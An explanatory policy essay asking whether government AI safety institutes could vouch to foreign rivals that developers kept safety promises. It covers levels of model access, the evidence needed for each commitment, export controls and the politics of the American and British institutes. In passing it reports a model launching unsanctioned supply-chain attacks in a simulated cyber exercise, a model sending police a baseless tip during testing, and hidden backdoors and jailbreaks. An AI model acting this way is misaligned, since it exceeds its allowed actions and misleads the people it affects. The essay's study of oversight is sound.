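# Could government AI safety institutes vouch for foreign rival developers?

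## What it means for a government institute to vouch for a foreign developer

AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or designing weapons. Britain and the United States launched the first two in November 2023, and China introduced a counterpart in February 2025. So far they have mainly done research and tested models. A newer question is whether they could also vouch for AI companies across a political rivalry, by telling one side that a developer on the other side has kept its safety promises. Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI safety. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported in September on a proposed system for notifying each other of dangerous incidents.

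Suppose an American developer and a Chinese developer each promise not to release a model whose hacking ability exceeds an agreed level unless agreed safeguards are in place. Each would keep the promise if it could count on the other to do the same. But each knows that safeguards take time and money, and that a competitor who skips them gets to market first, so each needs a way to check that the other is complying. Neither can send its engineers to read the other's test logs, and a press release would not prove compliance.

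States face the same difficulty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a government may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot trust others to follow, because limiting only its own could put it at a strategic disadvantage. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who would both gain from cooperating fail to do so because neither can rely on the other. Companies have a further reason to care. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that some developers, including Meta and OpenAI, define the risk they will accept relative to what their competitors have released. A company that wrongly believes a rival has dropped its safeguards might therefore loosen its own.

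An *attestation* is a statement by an outside body, the *attestor*, that a developer has or has not kept a stated commitment. The *inspected developer* is the company that made the commitment, and the *relying party* is the rival developer or government that has to decide whether to believe the attestation. In the hacking example, each company is the inspected developer for its own promise and the relying party for the other's. The attestor makes a *favourable finding* if it concludes that the company kept the commitment and an *adverse finding* if it concludes that the company broke it.

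If an institute clears a developer that broke its promise, the rival relying on that finding keeps holding back alone. The institute could also accuse a developer that complied, which may wreck an agreement that was working.

### The three institutes

The American institute is an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and in June 2025 became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. In autumn 2026 it took its present name, CAISSI, as part of a wider federal switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). Its mandate has changed along with its name.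 According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks are to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security. Its budget is small, at $10 million a year according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The British institute, UK AISI, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute around the time of the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. ABC News put CAISSI's allocation at about one-eighth of the British budget, so UK AISI's budget would be roughly $80 million a year.

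China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched alongside the Paris AI summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) described it as in effect a consortium of existing research institutions, with no clear sign that it was a formal government office. Some of its members are under ministries, and all are under state supervision. The association presents itself as China's representative to AI safety bodies abroad. As of July 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described a network that tests no models itself, though several of its members do. An attestation from "the Chinese institute" would therefore have to come from one of its members or from a state agency outside the network.

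### Testing a model and vouching for a company

These institutes know how to do *evaluations*, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation is narrower than an attestation about a company's conduct. In 2026, according to NIST, the American institute CAISI completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released on June 16. CAISI did not need Z.ai's consent because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so its trained parameters are public and anyone can run it. Two years earlier, according to DigiChina, the same company, then called Zhipu AI, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises from a summit in South Korea. Tests on the published model can measure how capable it is and how easily a user can get around its refusals, but they cannot establish whether Z.ai took the steps it had promised to take before release,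 because those would have happened inside the company.

The hacking promise has the same structure. An evaluation might establish that a certain model, under certain settings, scores below the agreed level. To attest that the developer kept its promise, the attestor must also know that the developer released the same model that was tested. If the score was above the level, the attestor must know that the safeguards were running and that no favoured customer received a version without them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "abstraction error" to test one component in isolation and draw a conclusion about the whole organisation. The paper uses "verification" to mean confirming that a specific claim or commitment is true, which is close to what an attestor does.

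An attestation also doesn't show whether the commitment was any good. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and the way the company applies it would contain the risk. If the two developers in the example set their hacking threshold too high, both could pass an honest compliance review and still release dangerous models.

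### Why consider governments

None of the three institutes was set up to vouch for companies to a foreign rival, and some of the most detailed work on checking AI developers relies on other organizations. Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer (large accounting firms, specialist AI evaluators, consultancies, AI audit firms, security auditors and law firms), none of them a government body. Brundage and colleagues consider governments but conclude that auditing should be mostly private, with public authorities setting standards and supervising the auditors. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep pace with new models, and that private auditing prevents power over AI oversight from concentrating in one place.

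Those are serious objections, and CAISSI's budget doesn't weaken the one about staff. But the two papers are mainly about vouching for developers to customers, investors, insurers and the domestic public. A promise between rivals about hacking or weapons requires other things of the attestor, and governments have some things that accounting firms and non-profit evaluators lack.

One of them is law. A private assessor works under a contract, and Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on confidential information. A government can, in principle, insist on its own terms. Homewood and colleagues list several American statutes that may reach AI developers, including the Defense Production Act and the export-control rules. According to Asia Society, the Commerce Department has already used the export-control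 rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. In China, developers of large language models have to pass security assessments under a registration system run by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

These powers mostly belong to agencies other than the institutes. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who best understand model testing have little authority and the bodies with authority lack testing skill. CAISI cannot license a model or block its release, and its agreements with developers are voluntary. Legal compulsion also works mainly at home. The US government can put pressure on a laboratory in California but has no comparable power over one in Hangzhou.

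Governments also know things about weapons and hacking that they do not share. To judge whether a model gives real help to someone building a nuclear device, an examiner has to know which steps are hard, and much of that knowledge is secret. Asia Society reports that since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, has worked with the national laboratories to test Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting. Unclassified work also draws on official knowledge. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the institute. The government chose the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale contributed its skill in building tests. A foreign relying party may find such expertise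 hard to use, though. If the examiner keeps both the test and the threshold secret, the Chinese company in the example cannot tell what "below the agreed level" meant.

The most practical argument for the institutes is that they already have access to AI laboratories. According to Asia Society, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have all arranged for CAISI to evaluate advanced models, and an executive order of June 2026 encourages developers of the most capable systems to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. NIST has also announced that the American and British institutes jointly tested a model before its release. Brundage and colleagues credit such pre-deployment work with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. They note that most outside evaluators see only what an ordinary user sees, while a few collaborations with government institutes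 have extended to internal documents and a model's written reasoning. This access gives the institutes a head start over any new body, but only with Western developers. Asia Society judged that, by mid-2026, American officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community.

### The double requirement

An attestation between rivals can work only if the inspected developer is willing to let the attestor in and the relying party is willing to believe what the attestor reports. These two parties have opposite fears about the arrangement.

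A developer that lets in outside inspectors risks a leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020, and one case in which an Amazon Web Services insider found a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to reach data stored by the bank Capital One. Those third parties had commercial relationships with the companies. An inspector who works for a rival state might also take home the model's parameters, the training methods or the weak points of the company's defences, so the developer's own government would have reason to forbid the visit even if the company agreed. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff: a state believes that the openness that would demonstrate its compliance will also make it less secure.

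The relying party has the opposite complaint, that the attestor may be too close to the company. A *home institute* belongs to the inspected developer's own government, and a *rival institute* belongs to the relying party's government. If CAISSI attests that the American developer kept the hacking promise, it acts as a home institute. It can probably get access, since it has agreements with the leading laboratories and poses no foreign espionage threat to them. But the Chinese company has to take the word of a government that would like American companies to win. If a Chinese body made the same attestation, the Chinese company would have far less reason to doubt it, but the American developer would almost certainly refuse to admit the inspectors. The result is the same if the countries are swapped. Home institutes tend to get access but aren't believed abroad. Rival institutes tend to have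 the reverse problem, since their own side believes them but the developer won't let them in.

The problem is hard to solve because the two requirements conflict. Asia Society gives an example from each side. When Chinese researchers argue that a proper safety assessment requires access to the system, Washington can easily interpret this as a demand for sensitive technology. Beijing, meanwhile, sees American laboratories' close cooperation with their government as a sign that companies are merging into the national-security state. Each new agreement that gives CAISI more access to an American laboratory may therefore make its favourable findings less credible in China.

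The rule has exceptions. An institute can test an open-weight model without the developer admitting it, though it would still need admission to check the company's conduct. A Chinese relying party would also have good reason to believe CAISI if it announced that an American company had broken its promise. And UK AISI is neither the home nor the rival institute when the parties are American and Chinese. It has tested American models before release, so American developers might admit it, but Beijing may well trust a close American ally little more than the Americans themselves.

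Anyone deciding whether to accept an institute's word, or to admit its staff, therefore needs to know five things about it. Can it see enough of the company to support its claim? Which government does it serve, and what does that government want from the result? What may its staff tell a foreigner, given that some of what they know is secret? Who can alter, delay or suppress a finding after the examiners have reached it? Have its previous reports on foreign developers held up? CAISI, the institute of a rival government, has evaluated models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, so there is already some material for answering the last question.

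## What has to be shown, and what access that takes

How much an attestor has to see depends on what the developer promised. Some promises are about a model, which outsiders can question themselves, but others are about what the company's staff did months ago, which questioning the model won't reveal.

### Levels of access

Evaluators classify access by how much of the model a tester can see and change. With *black-box* access, a tester can send the model prompts and read its answers. *Grey-box* access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, and often the ability to train the model further on the tester's own data. With *white-box* access, the tester can see and change all of the model's internal calculations.

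*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators need access to the model, time, and information such as details of the training data, the safeguards and the company's own test results. The paper defines three levels that combine model access with information. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information.

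Depth of access matters because a model can fail a hacking test either because it lacks the ability or because it refuses to use it. A tester with an ordinary account often can't tell which. Careful testers therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, and ask the developer to switch off its classifiers, the separate programs that screen prompts and answers. Even then, nobody can try every possible prompt. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger sets them off. Giving the tester the full training data would not make up for that.

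Time is often the scarcest of the three. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should allow at least 20 business days for most evaluations. UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, testers usually must rely on tests they already have, and they can't rerun the ones that fail. During a longer window, though, the developer may keep changing the model, and the attestor then has to establish that the released model is close enough to the one it examined.

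### Five commitments and their evidence

The table lists five promises that rival developers might exchange. "Ordinary paid access" means access through a customer's account, and "privileged access" means whatever access a developer grants to chosen testers before release.

| Commitment | Evidence of compliance | From published weights | From ordinary paid access | From privileged access before release | Only from inside the company |
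|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | Dated records of the company's tests, and a repeat of those tests on the same model | A thorough repeat, but only after release | A weak repeat, because refusals can hide abilities | A repeat before release, as thorough as time allows | Whether the company tested, when, and all of its results |
| Keep safeguards in place | Repeated attempts to get round them, and a list of who gets which version | Only the refusals trained into the model | The safeguards that one customer meets on one day | How well each safeguard works shortly before release | Exemptions for some customers, later changes, internal use |
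| Secure the model weights | Records of who can copy the weights, and trial break-ins | Does not apply, since anyone can download them | Nothing | Almost nothing | Nearly all of it |
| Stay under a limit on training or automation | Records of all the company's computing and of the work its AI agents do | The model's size, but not the computing that trained it | Nothing reliable | Only what the company chooses to disclose | Computing records, project logs, staff |
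| Report incidents | A comparison of internal incident logs with the reports filed | Nothing | Incidents that happen to be visible from outside | Incidents in the tester's own trials | The logs, and staff who know what the logs leave out |

The first row is about whether the company tested its model before release, which has to be established from dates and records. Anyone with the weights can run a hacking test and learn whether the model is dangerous, but a company that skipped its own tests and got lucky would pass. Developers sometimes offer their own word instead of records. OpenAI, for instance, assured METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A partner may accept that kind of assurance, but a rival would not.

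Safeguards are easier to test from outside, but a customer sees only the version the company serves them. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model that has relaxed safeguards and is available only to approved partners. Anthropic is open about this, but another company could hide a similar arrangement from a tester with a public account.

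Weight security poses a different problem, because an honest attestor might have to fail every developer. Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AISI's chief scientist, said in October that AI companies lack the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). If Irving is right, no leading developer can currently keep a promise that its weights are safe from foreign states. A promise to take certain named measures would be easier to keep and to check. The attestor would still have to study the company's defences, and details of those defences would be very useful to a rival state.

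A training limit shows how little the weights themselves record. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text:

$$\text{training operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

Suppose the agreed limit is 10²⁵ training operations and a company publishes a model with 100 billion parameters. Training it on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is within the limit, while 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is over it. The published file would be the same size either way. A tester might guess the amount of training from the model's performance, but better data or methods could also explain a strong result. Abandoned training runs would leave no trace in the file. An automation limit, a cap on how much of a company's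 research AI systems may do without people, is even harder to see from outside because it concerns how the staff work.

To vouch for a developer's incident reporting, an attestor has to show that no incidents were left out. Even an incident that involves outsiders may become public only because the developer discloses it. During testing, Anthropic's Claude tried to send the police a tip about an unsolved murder, though it had no genuine information, and the story came out because Anthropic disclosed it. An attestor could confirm that reporting was complete only by comparing the reports with the company's internal logs, and it would need some assurance that the logs were complete too. Governments may soon hold part of this record. President Trump's AI task force announced on October 9 that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses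 course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). If the task force shares those reports with the American institute, they would help it check American developers, but they would not help a Chinese institute do the same.

### What published weights leave out

Tests of published weights, like CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, cannot show how the company trained, tested or guarded the model, or what other models it keeps for internal use. A developer could publish a fairly weak model that passes every test and use a far stronger one internally. The American tests of DeepSeek's models have the same limit, however well they were done.

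For questions that testing can answer, though, a published model is better than anything UK AISI gets from an American developer, because the tester has white-box access and can take as long as it likes. Almost all of China's models are open source (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*), so American testers can examine the internals of most of them without asking anyone. Chinese testers can at best buy an account for the leading American models, which gives them the weakest kind of evidence. A Chinese relying party therefore has to depend much more on other people's assurances, at least until Chinese developers stop publishing their best models.

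### How the British institute tests American models

UK AISI is the working example of a state institute that tests foreign companies' closed models. It began testing soon after its launch, and in an early account of its work it said it had conducted several pre-release tests and signed a memorandum of understanding with its American counterpart. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank.

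The companies take part voluntarily. According to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI have given the institute more access than customers get, including non-public tools and details of how their safeguards work, in return for help with those safeguards. The institute did some of this work jointly with CAISI.

Two tests from 2026 show what such access makes possible. Before OpenAI publicly released GPT-6 Astra, the institute gave the model a simulated cybersecurity exercise and watched whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. OpenAI's classifiers were off, so the testers could see what the model would attempt when nothing blocked it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model made such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain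 attack reaches its target by tampering with software the target relies on. Because the exercise was simulated, the result concerns the model's tendencies and not a real break-in.

The second test used a practice network called Zero Energy, which imitates a well-defended company and has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models broke in, again with their safeguards disabled. The institute stressed that the results do not describe the models as the public uses them. A rival could misread such a report as evidence that OpenAI has kept or broken a promise to restrain the models, when it shows only that they can hack.

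The institute does publish bad news about companies whose goodwill it needs. Both reports are unflattering to OpenAI, and the institute has been as frank about Anthropic. Within days of the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, the head of the institute's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, announced "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", The Stack reported. Such a jailbreak gets round a model's refusals on almost any subject.

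The institute doesn't publish everything. According to techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, its initial policy was to keep its methods confidential, so that developers could not game the tests, and to release selected results without proprietary, sensitive or security-related material. It did not intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe". This is reasonable for an institute that advises its own government, but a foreign party relying on its evaluations would need more. That party would want to know who decides what counts as proprietary, since a company with that power could remove important findings. It would also want the institute to say plainly whether a system is safe.

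UK AISI's access was interrupted in September. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to the institute, the first time the company had left it out of testing before release, according to ITPro. Later that month, news came out that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, and was meant to secure American systems before partners saw the models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official who explained the policy with the words "Because they're American companies".

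By October 11 the White House had reversed itself, which Butcher credits to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Butcher reports that the institute could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The interruption had lasted about six weeks from the launch of Mythos 5.1. No law had changed in either country, but the access was voluntary, so a request was enough to stop it. In September, *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) had described this arrangement as a system of patronage that depended on the good grace of American companies and, officials suspected, of the US government.

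### Why it works between allies

One reason for American developers to let the British institute test their models is that it finds weaknesses they can then fix. A Chinese institute could find weaknesses too, but a developer would have to wonder whether the testers had reported all of them or kept a few for their government's hackers.

The fear of theft is also smaller with an ally. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of outside testing, including theft of the model, "capability reconstruction" (learning enough from the model to rebuild what it can do), and "access persistence", where a tester keeps access after the work ends. The paper covers private evaluators and excludes government regulators, but it treats state-sponsored spies as a threat to the process. With a rival country's institute, the company would have to plan for the possibility that the testers and the spies worked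 for the same government.

The companies' own government also has to tolerate the arrangement. In September, Washington briefly stopped tolerating such an arrangement with one of its closest allies, and it would be much slower to accept one with Beijing.

The last reason is that very little depends on what UK AISI finds. An embarrassing report may lead a developer to repair its safeguards, but no foreign company is using the result to decide whether to drop its own safeguards. Under a pact between rivals, an adverse finding could release the other side from its promise, so the developer and its government would both have a motive to limit what the testers saw. The British example is good evidence that a foreign state institute can do serious technical work on a company's unreleased models, but much weaker evidence that the company would stay as open if the result could make its country lose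 an advantage.

### Export rules as a barrier to inspection

Even a willing developer may need its government's permission to show a foreigner anything. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter that required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign national" meant anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, along with organizations incorporated elsewhere. The requirement therefore covered British government testers and Anthropic's own foreign-national employees. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone.

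Commerce withdrew the order on June 30 and stated in its letter that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Two weeks later, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that the government still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. The letter contradicts that on export licences, though Mythos models have never been open to the general public.

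The legal theory behind the order matters more to an inspector than its 18 days in force. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Showing controlled technology to a foreign inspector in California could therefore count as an export. Harvard Law Review doubts that this covers ordinary use of a model, because the user sees only the model's answers and not its weights or source code, so the company has arguably released no technology. Handing over the weights probably would count as a release. If that reading is right, black-box testing would carry the least legal risk, and white-box access, which gives the best evidence, would carry the most.

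No standing rule currently puts model weights on the American export control list, because the Commerce Department rescinded the Biden administration's rule in May 2025. But the Fable letter shows that the department can impose a licence requirement on one company overnight, in secret, on contested legal grounds. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented. An inspection agreement would be fragile unless the government licensed the visits in advance and promised not to revoke the licence partway through. Export restrictions also apply to some possible inspectors. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, has since 2025 been on the Entity List, the US government's register of foreign organizations subject to special export restrictions. Asia Society thought this would make the academy's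 participation in talks awkward.

China issued its own draft export controls on AI technologies in October 2026, so a Chinese developer might also need Beijing's permission to admit an American inspector.

### The dispute over access

When Chinese researchers ask for access and Washington suspects a demand for technology, each side has a good case.

The researchers are right that assessment needs access. Testers with only outside access miss dangerous abilities, and Charnock and colleagues, none of whom works for a Chinese institution, recommend deeper access for that reason. Chinese testers also have more to gain from deeper access than American testers do, because the leading American models are closed. If Beijing has to rely on American conduct when it holds its own developers to a promise, it can fairly ask for more access than a chat window provides.

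But the American worry applies even to researchers who ask in good faith, because access that helps them test a model can also help others copy or attack it. The probabilities that make a capability test more precise can also reveal a model's size and design. A tester who learns how to get past a classifier has learned something valuable to an attacker. A developer can even train its own model on large numbers of another model's plain answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has repeatedly accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and the company included no Chinese institution in Project Glasswing, the programme through which selected organizations use Mythos to strengthen their defences.

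MacCarthy and Schonander conclude that the two governments should keep access to American models off the agenda and exchange testing methods instead. That would be a sensible way to start a dialogue, but it would not support an attestation, because knowing how the other side tests is not evidence that it ran the tests.

There are ways to narrow the disagreement. A developer can let testers work on its premises, or through an interface that keeps the weights on its own servers, much as Huawei let British reviewers read its source code under controlled conditions. Charnock and colleagues think such controls could probably contain most of the risk, though they had ordinary evaluators in mind, not the staff of a rival state. The access needed also depends on which promise the inspector is checking. Of the five in the table, only pre-release testing and safeguards require access to the model.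 For the other three, the attestor needs security records, computing records and incident logs. Those are sensitive too, and a competitor could learn a good deal about a company's plans from a list of every large computation it has run. But an inspector can check a computing total or compare two sets of incident reports without using the model.

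## Whom the American and British institutes answer to

A rival has to consider what the inspectors' government wants, even if the inspectors see everything they ask for. That government sets their tasks, chooses their director and can decide what they publish. In the United States, most of this changed between June 2025 and November 2026. The British institute's position has changed much less.

### From safety institute to CAISSI

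Under President Biden, the US AI Safety Institute focused mainly on risk. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the institute's job as understanding the risks of AI systems and offering guidance on reducing them. The institute's strategic plan of May 2024 started from the ideas that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. But the institute was never neutral between the great powers. The Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of an international network of institutes in San Francisco, according to NIST. The network consisted of American allies and partners and did not include China.

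The Trump administration at first considered a mild change. In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release that kept largely the same responsibilities. Within days the word "safety" had gone. On June 3 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave CAISI six tasks. Some were ordinary work for a standards agency, such as writing guidelines and making voluntary testing agreements, but three bound the center to national advantage:

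- CAISI was to assess the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems" and the state of international competition in AI.
- It was to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence arising from use of adversaries' AI systems", including backdoors.
- It was to represent "U.S. interests internationally", guard against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome, and help "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

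In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration also instructed CAISI to study leading Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, quotes the instruction in a letter to Lutnick.

The second renaming, part of the federal switch to "super intelligence", mattered much less. It followed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), a September 29 executive order that applied to every department and agency, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST's current task list for CAISSI is almost word for word the June 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI".

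Commentators disagree about how much the 2025 change meant. Carvao (2025) read it as a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name. MacKenzie's reading fits the center's daily work, since it kept testing models under voluntary agreements. But a foreign company has more reason to agree with Carvao, because the 2025 statement also made the people who test models responsible for defending American companies abroad.

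### From "Safety" to "Security" in Britain

UK AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023. The taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Its advisory board included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. When ministers turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, they gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. They also said it was not a regulator.

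Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. It would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute stayed inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but Kyle gave its security partners a larger role. They include the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. The institute also set up a joint team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse.

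The British announcement had nothing like the American language about adversaries and dominance. But Kyle did say that the institute would protect the citizens of Britain and its allies from people who would use AI against them, and a Chinese developer would notice that this does not include China's citizens.

### The clauses a foreign developer would object to

A Chinese company would probably object first to the word "adversary", which labels it an opponent before any testing. Its lawyers would worry more about where the inspectors' notes might go. The Commerce Department told CAISI to coordinate with the intelligence agencies and to collaborate regularly with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls. An inspector checking a limit on training would need the company's computing records, which might show which American chips it had obtained and how. The Bureau,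 which is in the same department as CAISI, decides whether the company may buy more.

UK AISI has a similar problem because it works with GCHQ, which both defends British networks and spies on foreign ones. If UK AISI found a weakness in a Chinese laboratory's defences, GCHQ could find it useful. American companies have less reason to mind, because GCHQ and American intelligence already share a great deal.

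None of these clauses forbids fair testing. Nobody has instructed either institute to reach a particular result, and both governments benefit from accurate measurements of foreign models, since a government that misjudges its rival's abilities will plan badly. The American mandate is more likely to produce bias through what it tells CAISI to test. CAISI must search adversaries' systems for covert malicious behaviour and foreign influence, but its task list doesn't require the same search of American systems. Even scrupulous testers who followed that list would record more faults in Chinese models.

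When CAISI acts as the home institute, its duty to represent American interests creates a conflict. Suppose its examiners discover that an American laboratory broke the hacking promise. Reporting the breach would strengthen the case for foreign regulation, which CAISI is also required to guard against. A conscientious examiner might report it anyway, but a Chinese party relying on CAISI's findings would know about that mandate and have no way to tell whether the examiner was conscientious.

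### The American chain of command in 2026

In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after Burns started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) cites a report by The Hill that Burns was removed because of those ties. There are good reasons not to let a company's former employee run the office that tests its models, but the White House could have kept Burns away from Anthropic's models instead. Removing the director over a dispute with one company suggests that an examiner's standing depends partly on which companies the White House likes.

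At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center: Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The invitation became public only in October, in a report by The Information that Reuters relayed in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Cairncross's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to hold new models back from the British testers.

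The Commerce Department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. In May, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the department removed without explanation a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the pause would last while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order on AI, which created a classified testing process.

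Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a June 30 letter, which his office published as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He addressed it to Cairncross and Kratsios, although CAISI belongs to Lutnick's department. The letter praised the center for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models, so even this argument for openness rested on competition with China.

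The pause had exceptions. On July 17 CAISI (2026) published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The same month it and the British institute released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from Moonshot AI. There may be an innocent reason why both reports concern Chinese models, since tests of American models before release draw on company secrets and tests of open-weight models such as these don't. To Beijing, though, the institute would seem to be publishing the faults of foreign companies and keeping quiet about those of its own.

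Fall resigned on July 20, after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, and The Hill reported that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Khanna, citing press reports, described the resignation as another ouster. Arvind Raman took over as acting head while continuing as director of NIST.

In a letter of August 13, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the departures, the missing web page and the blocked reports. He also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The main findings on GLM-5.2 cover ability, safeguards and resistance to attack, but not censorship. That omission may have spared Chinese companies some embarrassment. Officials might have ordered it to protect the AI talks that, according to Asia Society, came out of the Trump-Xi summit in May, or CAISI's scientists might have thought the test was poor.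 Outsiders can't tell which, and a Chinese company that benefited from one such decision could suffer from the next.

On August 19 the Commerce Department rewrote its scientific integrity policy. In a letter to Lutnick posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), one senator objected that the new version dropped commitments to protect data against suppression, delay or alteration, and left out independent review of methods. Senator Wyden's office (2026) made a similar complaint in October and named NIST among the department's scientific bodies. Both letters are chiefly about the census and economic statistics, and neither describes an altered AI evaluation. Still, the department withdrew a written promise that foreign users of its evaluations could have held it to.

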